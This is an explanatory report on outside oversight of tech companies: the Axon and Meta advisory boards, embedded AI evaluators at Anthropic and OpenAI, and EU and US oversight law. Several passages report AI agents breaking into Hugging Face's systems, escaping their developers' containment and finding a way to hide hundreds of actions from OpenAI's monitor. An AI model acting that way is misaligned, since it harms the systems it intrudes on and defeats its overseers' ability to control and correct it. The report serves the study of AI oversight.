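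In the spring of 2022, Axon asked its advisory board about a small trial of police drones armed with Tasers. The idea was that an officer might use the drone instead of firing a gun. The board voted 8–4 against the trial. Because it knew Axon might go ahead anyway, it also worked on the controls a responsible trial would need, and it had begun a public report on the subject.

On 24 May a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Nine days later Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced that the company was developing Taser drones to stop mass shootings. Axon would install them in schools and other buildings, and a human operator would fly them using live camera feeds. The board had never reviewed this use, which would have put weapons and constant surveillance in places full of children. Its members heard of the plan shortly before the announcement and asked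 Smith to hold back. When he went ahead, the board criticised him publicly.

On 5 June Smith announced that Axon was pausing the project. He said he had meant to start a conversation about a possible solution, and he regretted that some members had chosen to leave before the company could answer their questions. The next day nine members published their resignation, writing that they had lost faith in Axon as a responsible partner.

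The effects of the resignations and the public criticism are hard to separate, because when Smith announced the pause, the press was already attacking the plan and he knew that members were leaving. But the board's private vote had clearly not been enough, since Axon responded to an 8–4 vote against a narrow trial by announcing something much more ambitious. It paused that plan three days later, once the dispute was public.

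Axon also gave up little by stopping, because it had no finished drone to sell and no customers waiting for one. It had paused the project rather than cancelled it, so it could return to the drone once people had stopped paying attention, without the nine members who knew the most about the idea's weaknesses.

### Resignation as a form of pressure

An adviser whom a company has overruled can still resign. Companies appoint advisers partly for their reputations, and while respected experts sit on a panel, customers and legislators may assume that they are broadly content with the company's conduct. A public resignation withdraws that support, attracts press coverage and makes it harder to recruit good replacements. A group resignation does more damage because the company cannot dismiss it as the act of one eccentric member.

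Panel members can put pressure on a company by resigning, but only once. After they resign, they no longer see the company's plans or vote on its next product, and the company may replace them with people who are less likely to object. An adviser considering resignation therefore has to weigh the harm of the current decision against the harm they might prevent by staying. There is nearly always a reason to wait, since a worse decision may come later. But if members always wait, the company learns that it can safely overrule them, and the panel exerts no pressure.

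The threat of resignation is more useful than the act, provided the company believes it. Members can make the threat more credible by agreeing in advance on what would make them resign, such as the launch of a product they all oppose, and telling the company privately. They also need to be free to explain their resignation publicly. An adviser bound by a strict confidentiality agreement may be unable to say why they resigned, and outsiders may mistake the resignation for an ordinary change of job.

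Resignation works less well against an organisation that doesn't depend on its advisers' reputations. Three members of the FDA's neurology committee resigned over aducanumab, but the approval stood because doctors could prescribe the drug with the FDA's permission, even without the committee's support. Axon, by contrast, was selling a controversial idea to schools and parents, who had no reason to trust it without independent support.

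No report describes a resignation from OpenAI's council over the January meeting. Two names are missing from the later list, but this does not show whether anyone left in protest, since people leave unpaid or part-time roles for many reasons. OpenAI shelved the feature within about ten weeks, so any members who stayed to argue avoided resigning needlessly, though they could not have known this in January.

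### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board has powers that the other two panels lacked. Meta must carry out the Board's binding rulings on individual posts within seven days, unless doing so would break the law, and must publicly respond to its non-binding policy recommendations within 60 days. Meta funds the Board through a trust, to which it initially committed $130 million, so it can't easily cut off the money during a dispute. But Meta decides whether to add more when the trust runs low.

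The Oversight Board's binding rulings matter less than its recommendations, which Meta is free to refuse. The Board decides a few dozen cases a year, while Meta removes or restores many millions of posts. A ruling can restore one user's photograph, but helping the next user with the same problem requires a change to Meta's policy or software.

Meta can also change its policies without asking its Oversight Board. In January 2025 it loosened its rules on hateful speech and ended its fact-checking programme in the United States. The Board complained in April that Meta had made the changes hastily and without following its usual procedure. It could recommend that Meta study the effects of the new policies, but it could not reverse the policies themselves.

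The Board depends on Meta for most of its evidence, which it requests through written questions on each case. It reported asking 156 questions in the cases it decided up to June 2021. Meta, then called Facebook, answered 130 (83%), partly answered 12 and declined to answer 14. This is a high rate for a body without subpoena power, but it doesn't reflect how important each question was. When the Board reviewed the suspension of Donald Trump's account, the company refused to answer seven of its 46 questions and part of two others. Some of the refusals concerned whether Facebook's design had made his posts more visible and contributed to the attack on the US Capitol, and those answers would have revealed more about the product than most of the other 37.

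The rate also leaves out questions the Board did not know to ask. Facebook's cross-check programme gave posts by many prominent users an extra review before the company would remove them. Facebook did not mention the programme when it referred the Trump case to the Board, and described it only after the Board asked whether Trump's account had received ordinary treatment. It then said the programme affected a "small number" of decisions. In September 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported from leaked documents that cross-check had covered 5.8 million users in 2020.

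The Board concluded the next month that Facebook had not been "fully forthcoming". The company had sometimes supplied incomplete information or failed to supply relevant information at all. Facebook admitted that it should not have said cross-check applied to a small number of decisions, and asked the Board to review the whole programme. In December 2022 the Board found that cross-check served Meta's business interests more than its stated commitment to human rights, and made 32 recommendations. Meta accepted most of them at least in part.

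A whistleblower exposed the gap in the Board's information, as one did with Microsoft and SolarWinds. Because the Board had the right to publish, it could use what the whistleblower revealed, and it accused Meta in its own name of misleading it. The members of OpenAI's council have made no comparable statement, and the public knows their opinion only because somebody spoke to a newspaper.

The Board's headline figure of 74% includes unfinished work, and Meta marked only about a quarter of the recommendations on its latest list as complete. The Board's own staff check Meta's claims and separately label recommendations that Meta says it has carried out without publishing proof. This is better than accepting Meta's word, but the staff still rely mainly on what Meta publishes or chooses to show them, and the Board has its own reason to want a high score.

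### Credibility without control

Critics argue that a company gets most of the benefit of a panel when it announces the members. Newspapers report that distinguished experts are advising it, which may reassure parents or regulators a little. The company gets this credit before the experts have given any advice, and keeps it even if it later ignores them in private. OpenAI's council fits this description well. For about two months after the January meeting, anyone who looked up the company's safeguards would have found eight respected names but no sign that all eight thought its next product dangerous.

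Defenders can reply that panels help most before a product exists, when changes are easy to make. An engineer can rewrite a warning message in an afternoon, but after the launch the same change may need new tests, new translations and an admission that the first version was wrong. Companies are also more willing to show unfinished work to people who will keep it confidential. An FDA committee meets in public after the main trials, which is too late to improve a badly designed trial.

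The public record probably understates how often advisers change a company's plans. Journalists write about advisers who quit or are ignored, but rarely about a feature that a company privately dropped after advisers objected. If OpenAI's council had talked the company out of three bad ideas in its first month, outsiders might never have heard about it. However, a panel that achieved nothing would look the same from outside, and most examples of success come from the companies themselves.

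The existing examples suggest that company panels can improve how a company builds a product but are much less able to stop it from building one. OpenAI took advice on the wording of messages to parents, and Axon gave up facial recognition when it did not work well enough to sell. Both companies lost little by agreeing. When the advice threatened something its chief executive had publicly promised or badly wanted, neither company accepted it until other people objected too.

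More access would not remove that limit, because the company still makes the decision even when outside evaluators can examine its internal systems instead of relying on a briefing. But a company can publish the advice and its reply after a delay, which keeps the benefits of private advice and still lets outsiders judge whether it listened. OpenAI could have published the January warning and its reply in late March, when it no longer had a launch to protect.

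## Outside evaluators working inside AI companies

OpenAI's well-being council depended largely on what the company told it about an unreleased product. Embedded evaluation should let outsiders see more. Staff from another organisation work inside an AI company with access close to an employee's, so they can examine unreleased models, internal records and training still under way. Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 to admit such evaluators. Anthropic did so in October, and OpenAI signed narrower agreements in November. Neither company's published terms give the evaluators a say over whether to release a model.

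### Two pledges and a White House accord

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier developer give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). The evaluators would check whether the company kept to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess whether its models were aligned, meaning that they behaved as their developers intended. Amodei committed Anthropic to this without waiting for its rivals. He cited banking as a precedent, because government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees.

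The comparison with bank supervisors makes Anthropic's plan look stronger than it is. A bank supervisor works for a public authority that can penalise the bank, and the bank can't remove the supervisor, whereas Anthropic can withdraw its evaluators' access.

Sam Altman said on 12 September that OpenAI would follow Anthropic, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). He too promised evaluators "employee-like access". Both companies also said evaluators should control their own reports. Reuters quotes Amodei as saying evaluators should publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI as promising them "editorial independence".

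On 29 September executives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They agreed to monitor their models, have an internal team check the monitoring, work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", and appoint a board committee to receive the reports. The accord is not legally enforceable, as Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* points out, though President Trump called it "morally binding". Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign.

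The accord is much weaker than the two pledges. It sets no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so each company can pick its own auditor and negotiate what the auditor examines. A company could probably keep its word by hiring a firm for a few weeks and sending the results only to its board.

### What METR can see at Anthropic

Anthropic gave the first employee-like access to METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) explains why. The company wants to be publicly accountable for its safety decisions but can't publish all the relevant information, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. It therefore lets evaluators see the information and publish their evidence and conclusions.

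Six METR employees have Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters. This is a large change from METR's earlier review of part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, in which the company assesses the dangers of its models. For that review, METR worked mostly from documents. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists a version of the report that included five passages withheld from the public, a draft of an internal review, and written answers to more than two dozen questions. Reviewers can find weak arguments this way, but they learn only the facts that the company chose to write down for them. An embedded team can look for evidence that the report left out.

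Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture (the design of a model's network) remain off limits. There are ordinary reasons for these exclusions, but each could hide something important. Some misuse may be visible only in customers' conversations. After a serious incident, companies often have lawyers direct the investigation, which can make part of the record privileged. A change in architecture could make a model's reasoning harder for people to follow, and METR would have to infer this from the model's behaviour.

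Anthropic says it cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or company practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, and CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* (2026) reports that these cover areas such as customer data, privileged information and some architectural details. METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing what was withheld. METR also intends to describe the scope, access and limitations of its work in its report, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

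The headline of Boero (2026), *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, adds that the company will not be able to silence the evaluators. This is nearly true of findings METR has already made. But if METR objects to a redaction, the passage stays redacted, and readers must decide whether to believe METR or Anthropic without seeing it.

Critics doubt that METR can examine enough of Anthropic. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag that six people "cannot audit a frontier AI lab", since large banks have whole teams of resident examiners who follow procedures established over decades. He expects the six to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. Gyges agrees that METR has too few staff, and adds that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Krell would still rather have the six than not, which seems sensible. A small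 team can establish that a particular problem exists, but if it reports nothing about the rest of the company, that is only weak evidence that all is well there.

### One finding at three levels

Anthropic is developing three levels of access for evaluators:

| Level | Access | Publication | Known example |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First** | A narrowly defined investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
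| **Second** | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can redact and the evaluator can publicly challenge the redactions | None announced |
| **Third** | Close to an employee's | Similar to the second level | METR |

Suppose Anthropic says in a risk report that its monitoring software catches nearly all attempts by AI agents to hide their actions. An evaluator tests the software on 200 such attempts, and it misses 80 of them.

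At the first level, the evaluator could discover this only if the agreed investigation included the monitoring software. The evaluator would then tell Anthropic, which could fix the software and approve the report. If Anthropic refused approval, the public would go on believing the original claim.

A second-level evaluator could publish the 40% failure rate without permission. Anthropic might remove the description of how the agents escaped notice, with some justification, because others could copy the method. If it also removed the number of failures, the evaluator could say publicly that the company had redacted evidence readers needed.

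An evaluator at the third level could learn much more about the cause. It might find in internal records that a team had measured the same failure rate months earlier, or that the software performed even worse in daily use. Its right to publish would be about the same as at the second level, so the main advantage of the third level is the chance to find problems that Anthropic did not know about or did not mention.

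At every level Anthropic could go on using the software.

METR and Anthropic disagreed over how to describe the effect of AI on the speed of Anthropic's research. The public version of Anthropic's August risk report said that AI had sped up the company's research considerably, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a confidential version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though the company also thought the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

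METR was right about this, since many readers of "not yet by a factor of 2" would have guessed a figure well below 1.97. METR published the review on 5 November. Its *Updates* describes the review as an external review of one section of the risk report, the kind of work METR did before it had staff inside Anthropic. Brinsa complains that the public got METR's verdict without most of the evidence. Even so, METR was able to publish a verdict that contradicted the impression Anthropic had given on a sensitive subject.

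### The dispute over publication

Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as recently as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict editorial control over what embedded evaluators could publish. The companies had promised the opposite about three weeks earlier. By 8 October, one of these people said, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved past the issue of editorial control.

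The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. They discussed having their own employees watch the embedded teams, and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. The risk is real because METR works with several competing companies. METR also had two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed its public systems for weaknesses. METR believes they reached no sensitive information.

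METR already takes precautions that address some of the companies' concerns. Its *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes background checks, six levels of confidentiality, and training in which staff practise answering awkward questions. Only the researchers evaluating a non-public model can see what it writes. Barring one person from working at two companies at once would add some protection and have few drawbacks. Barring a whole organisation from doing so would have more drawbacks, because the field has only a few dozen organisations and an evaluator who has seen several companies can recognise when one is unusually careless. Having a company employee watch the evaluators would protect secrets, but staff would be less likely to speak frankly in front of a colleague.

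The same fact can be both a trade secret and evidence of danger. For example, the details of a training method may explain why a model deceives its users and also be worth a lot of money to a competitor. A contract seen by Reuters bars evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. If a company defines confidential information broadly enough, such a clause lets it block almost as much as a veto would.

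Anthropic replied that Reuters' account did not accurately characterise all of its discussions. It said it had made clear, in current talks with evaluators it already knew, that they controlled their methods, conclusions and publications. With new firms, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while the two sides got used to working together. These terms match the three levels it announced a few days later, and they mean that Amodei's promise of publication "without editorial control" does not yet cover evaluators at the first level.

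OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions. But it had not followed this practice in a pilot from 21 July to 11 August, when the safety nonprofits METR and Redwood Research each had one researcher inside OpenAI testing the system it uses to monitor its AI agents. The evaluators gave OpenAI a 61-page report and agreed to publish only a broad summary. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI could redact sensitive information and that the evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions. The evaluators expected more openness in later work.

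On 14 October, the day before Anthropic's announcement, METR proposed that developers let evaluators interview staff privately and publish promptly, and that readers be able to learn about any redactions and limits on access. Anthropic's terms meet the condition about redactions and access limits fairly well. Anthropic has also said that embedded evaluators can speak with its staff, but this does not guarantee that the conversations will be private.

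More than 200 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, have signed a public letter from September asking that evaluators have, at minimum, broad access, independent control of findings and protection from retaliation. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes what appears to be the same letter and mentions a further condition, that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess.

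### Who chooses the evaluators and who pays

In mid-September, Anthropic announced its first embedded evaluator, Accenture, a consulting firm that already had other business with the company. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, would lead the work. Anthropic is paying for the work directly, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. Since December 2025, the two have run a joint business group that promotes Anthropic's products to large companies. Their press releases on the evaluation did not address this potential conflict of interest, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*.

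Under Anthropic's own criteria, an evaluator should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture, which owns Faculty, may be large enough to meet the second condition. But if Faculty published a damaging report on Claude, Anthropic's main family of models, colleagues elsewhere in Accenture would have to sell Claude to clients who had read it. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators are useful only "if people can trust what they report". A separate owner would make that trust easier to earn. By mid-October, Anthropic said that all its other evaluators had more limited access and publication rights than METR.

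SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' knowledge of biology, is at Anthropic's first level and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report. Anthropic has said that it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after the review, which gives SecureBio an incentive to review the company favorably. SecureBio may well ignore this incentive, but outsiders have no way to check.

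SecureBio has also had to accept OpenAI's timetable. Before the release of GPT-6 Astra, the two agreed on an evaluation of five business days, but SecureBio received only four and reduced the scope of its work to fit. According to a standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. We know how little time SecureBio had only because it disclosed the figures. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out that outside evaluators often get limited access and information and little time, which makes their results less rigorous. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power".

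METR takes no payment for its assessments. By August 2026 it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, so losing any one company's goodwill would not threaten its funding. It still needs things only the companies can provide, above all access to unreleased models. METR's *Featured Research* lists Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI among the companies that have given it access to models and free use of them. METR has acknowledged that this gives it an incentive to stay on good terms with these companies.

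Some METR staff also have close friends, relatives or other close personal ties at AI companies, and METR works in a shared research centre that hosts some company employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw from reviewing Anthropic if it were held to the legal independence standard for accountants. Robin Bloomfield, who founded a British firm that assesses the safety of complex systems, told NPR that people with enough expertise will usually have met those they assess.

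Bloomfield is probably right, at least while the field is so small. But his argument explains only why evaluators know people at the companies, not why the companies should choose the evaluators. Another body could choose from the same few dozen organisations, which would give evaluators less reason to worry about being invited back. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

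### The review of the Hugging Face incident

Evaluators have described this pressure. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and software. OpenAI invited METR and Redwood to investigate, and they published their report on 26 August.

The two nonprofits had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. OpenAI gave them transcripts of what the agents had done, but the researchers noticed gaps and received a more complete set only on the last visit. If they had kept to the original plan, they would have based their findings on a less complete record. Unlike an NTSB investigator, they could not subpoena the missing transcripts. They also had no full list of what OpenAI held, so they may have missed other gaps.

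OpenAI redacted non-public information from the report. METR and Redwood also changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed, stood by the findings and praised the access they eventually received. But they admitted that worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

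This candid admission should affect how people read the report. The findings may all be correct, but a reader can't tell which criticisms would have been sharper if METR and Redwood had not needed to think about being invited back. METR is now investigating similar incidents at Anthropic, where it has even more access to lose.

In the months after the incident, OpenAI reviewed its agents' activities and notified organisations whose systems they had affected, and Altman made his promise about embedded evaluators. These were responses to the incident and the public alarm about it, so they are hard to credit to the METR report in particular.

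The pilot review of OpenAI's monitoring system is better evidence that outside evaluators led a company to make changes. METR and Redwood found several new vulnerabilities, including a way for agents to hide hundreds of actions. OpenAI said it had since repaired all those that affected its product safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the repairs when they published their summary in October.

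### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the beginning of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni said he had worked on it too.

Korbak and Balesni both linked their dismissals to their contact with evaluators. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him orally that the reason was "the way I communicated with METR", but had not said what he had done wrong. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed OpenAI had really dismissed him for warning for months that it was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations.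 He took this as an accusation of leaking company secrets and denied sharing any.

OpenAI said the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It denied that the dismissals were about "safety concerns or speaking out", according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The Wall Street Journal, as quoted in the thezvi newsletter's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, reported that OpenAI accused them of sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. OpenAI also said the misconduct went further, but did not give details publicly.

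Both sides seem to accept that communication with outsiders was part of OpenAI's complaint, but they disagree about whether the researchers broke the rules and whether OpenAI used the rules as a pretext. Nobody outside the company has enough evidence to settle this. OpenAI may have had good grounds, and an employer can reasonably dismiss people who mishandle valuable secrets.

The dismissal affects evaluators regardless of who is right. Embedded evaluators learn a great deal from employees who volunteer information, and OpenAI's remaining employees have now seen the company dismiss its main contact with METR. In a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership, the three researchers warned that former colleagues had become afraid to speak and asked the company to keep its promise on outside evaluators. OpenAI replied that it agreed with their recommendations and remained committed to embedded evaluation.

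### OpenAI's agreements of November 2026

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. The table draws on the terms quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. METR is examining reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its results.

| Assessor | What it examines | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| **Apollo Research** | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Four months; strict rules on using what employees say |
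| **METR** | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than the survey METR had proposed |
| **Transluce** | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; cannot publish results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| **Goodfire** | The inner workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some findings |

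ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI's outside assessors can use source code, training data, monitoring systems and intermediate versions of models, depending on their task. Apollo has a team of six and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. These terms resemble METR's at Anthropic.

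The rules on talking to employees are much tighter. OpenAI approves in advance a list of staff whom Apollo's assessors can talk to. If anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Apollo can't publish information from any employee discussion unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer says that managers ignored a warning about a model, Apollo can look for supporting documents, but if the warning was spoken in a meeting, Apollo will probably need OpenAI's attestation. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report only that OpenAI declined and how this limits Apollo's conclusions.

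Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). None can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where employees discuss their work. Korbak called Altman's September promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back".

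OpenAI answered that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list. The newsletter writer who set out the terms thinks they break Altman's promise, but he considers the partners credible and the investigations valuable. He also points out that nobody forced OpenAI to do any of this. That seems fair, but employee-like access means being able to read the company's messages and talk to a colleague without first asking permission.

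The terms also omit the first task in Amodei's proposal. None of the four assessors will check generally whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. METR had asked to examine incidents inside the company, citing Hugging Face as its example, and OpenAI agreed to an assessment of one training run. A second METR assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, depends on agreement about its scope.

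Goodfire's independence is the most doubtful of the four. OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire turned the idea down. Much of its work will be helping OpenAI's researchers find faults in training, which is useful but closer to consulting than to auditing.

### Who decides on a release

The published terms of these arrangements do not let an evaluator delay or stop a model's release. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) complained in April that developers had no obligation to listen to the outsiders who tested their models. Embedded evaluators know far more than those testers did, but a company can still overrule them. Under the White House accord, a committee of the company's own board should ensure that the problems an auditor finds are fixed.

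Like the companies' expert panels, embedded evaluators probably have the most influence early in a model's development. METR could find misbehaviour during OpenAI's training run in time for engineers to correct it. If it found a serious problem a week before launch, OpenAI could release the model before METR had finished its report.

OpenAI and Transluce plan a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027. OpenAI intends to show Transluce how its safety test results inform its decisions to release models. Transluce might then be able to report that OpenAI had released a model despite a bad result, but it would have no power to prevent the release.

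## European and American laws that give outside AI reviewers legal backing

Anthropic and OpenAI decide what the evaluators on their premises may see, and can end the arrangement. Lawmakers have begun to give outside reviewers legal backing. The European Union has attached a panel of scientists to a regulator that can demand information from an AI company and have a model withdrawn from the market. Illinois will require large developers to hire an auditor every year, and a bill in Congress would do the same nationwide. Neither the panel nor the auditors can stop a release themselves.

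### The EU's scientific panel

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on companies that supply general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The heaviest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", a category meant for the most capable ones. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026.

Article 68 of the Act provides for a scientific panel to advise the AI Office. Its members must be independent of any AI company. The European Commission recruited 60 experts, most of them academics, for renewable 24-month terms, with no more than three from any country. It publishes their declarations of interest, which is useful because the field is small. One member, Marius Hobbhahn, co-founded Apollo Research, which agreed in November to assess OpenAI's models.

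The panel advises on which models belong in the systemic-risk category and how to test them, and it can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" about a particular model. The European Commission's online copy of *Article 90* allows an alert when the panel has reason to suspect either that a model "poses concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or that it meets the conditions for the systemic-risk category. An alert on the second ground can lead the Commission to subject the model to that category's heavier duties.

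An alert must name a contact at the company and set out the facts and the panel's reasons. It can include information that the panel gathered on its own initiative, so the members, unlike those of an FDA committee, don't have to wait for a question from the agency they advise, in this case the Commission. SpringLex's *Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025), a copy of the implementing rules, requires a simple majority of the panel's members to issue an alert, which means at least 31 of the 60.

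### From an alert to a fine

The panel decides whether to send an alert, and the Commission or its AI Office takes every later decision:

| Step | Who decides | What the company may have to do | The panel's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Qualified alert (Article 90)** | Panel | Nothing | Writes and sends it |
| **Request for information (Article 91)** | Commission | Supply documents and answers | Can ask the Commission to make a request |
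| **Evaluation (Article 92)** | AI Office, after consulting the member states' AI Board | Give access to the model, including its source code | Members may carry it out if the Commission appoints them |
| **Corrective measure (Article 93)** | Commission | Comply with the Act, reduce the risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model | No formal part |
| **Fine (Article 101)** | Commission | Pay | No formal part |

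Article 90 allows, but does not require, the Commission to use its powers after an alert. The Commission must inform the AI Board first, but it has no deadline for a decision and does not have to tell anyone if it does nothing. The US Transportation Secretary, by contrast, has 90 days to answer an NTSB recommendation.

The panel cannot demand documents itself. Article 91 lets it ask the Commission to request information the panel needs for its work, but the Commission can refuse. "Reason to suspect" is therefore a sensible threshold for an alert, since the panel may have to issue one before anyone has obtained the evidence.

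If the Commission acts, a company can't safely ignore it. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that a request for information must set a deadline and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model. If that evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can ask the company to take measures to reduce it. The Act also calls this a request, but the Commission can fine a company that refuses. The company may also offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding.

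Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage is higher for any company with turnover above €500 million. The company has a right to be heard before it is fined, and can challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice.

### The panel's first months

No qualified alert had become public by December 2026. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, an account of the panel's work published on 25 November, mentions none. The panel may still have sent one, because alerts travel through a secure channel and members have signed confidentiality declarations. But the panel is also new, as the Commission appointed it in June and its members first met in person on 23 November.

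The Commission did not need an alert before its AI Office sent the first binding requests for information on 29 August. Some of the requests covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. In October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), reports that the AI Office had judged the documents the two companies disclosed voluntarily to be insufficient.

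On 9 October Virkkunen called a special meeting of the panel to discuss AI agents that had escaped their developers' control. The panel then contributed questions for further requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies had to say when their models had broken out of containment, whether this had affected the EU, and what they had changed as a result. The Commission sent both companies more questions on 6 November.

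Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that the panel's advice also led to the requests about security, evaluation and monitoring. This is doubtful because requests on those subjects had gone out six weeks before the special meeting. Still, the panel helped write questions that two companies were legally obliged to answer, which METR could not do when OpenAI's transcripts had gaps.

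The law has not given the Commission complete information either. In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen says that the companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but that officials had learned of some from the press. She also says that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. The Commission can fine a company for withholding a record but can't obtain one that the company never made. The NTSB had the same problem with Ford.

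Some lawyers also doubt that the Act applies to these incidents, because the models were still in testing and not on the market. A Commission official told reporters that the rules don't cover the test itself but do apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market, which the official said had happened with Hugging Face. No court has ruled on this reading, and if one rejected it, the Commission would find it harder to act on an alert before a model's release, when a warning would be most useful.

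The EU AI Act requires companies to evaluate models with systemic risk. The duty to bring in independent evaluators comes from a code of practice, which allows exceptions. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed the code. Virkkunen simplified this when she described testing by outside experts as an obligation under the Act.

### The Advisory Forum

The Act also creates an Advisory Forum, which is larger than the panel but has less influence over enforcement. The European Commission chose 174 members from more than 700 applicants in industry, civil society and academia. They serve for two years alongside permanent members such as the EU's cybersecurity and fundamental rights agencies.

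The forum gives opinions and recommendations at the request of the Commission or the AI Board, on matters such as technical standards and the practical difficulties of applying the Act. It has no equivalent of the qualified alert, so members who learned of a dangerous model could write to the AI Office only as anyone else could. This restriction is reasonable because the forum includes AI companies, which might use alerts against their competitors.

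### Illinois: an audit of the company's own promises

The American measures give the developer more control over choosing the reviewer. The table uses summaries by Cooley (2026) and Carahsoft for the Illinois law, GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) for the enacted California text, and the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) for the text of the federal bill.

| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 | FRONTIER Act, for the largest developers |
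|---|---|---|---|
| **Status** | Law; audits from 2028 | Law, but voluntary for developers | Bill |
| **Who picks the reviewer** | Developer | Developer, if it wants a review | Developer, from verifiers licensed by the Commerce Department |
| **What the developer must show** | Materials needed to check that it follows its own safety framework | Whatever the two sides agree | Unredacted records, staff and systems needed to judge whether its safeguards are adequate |
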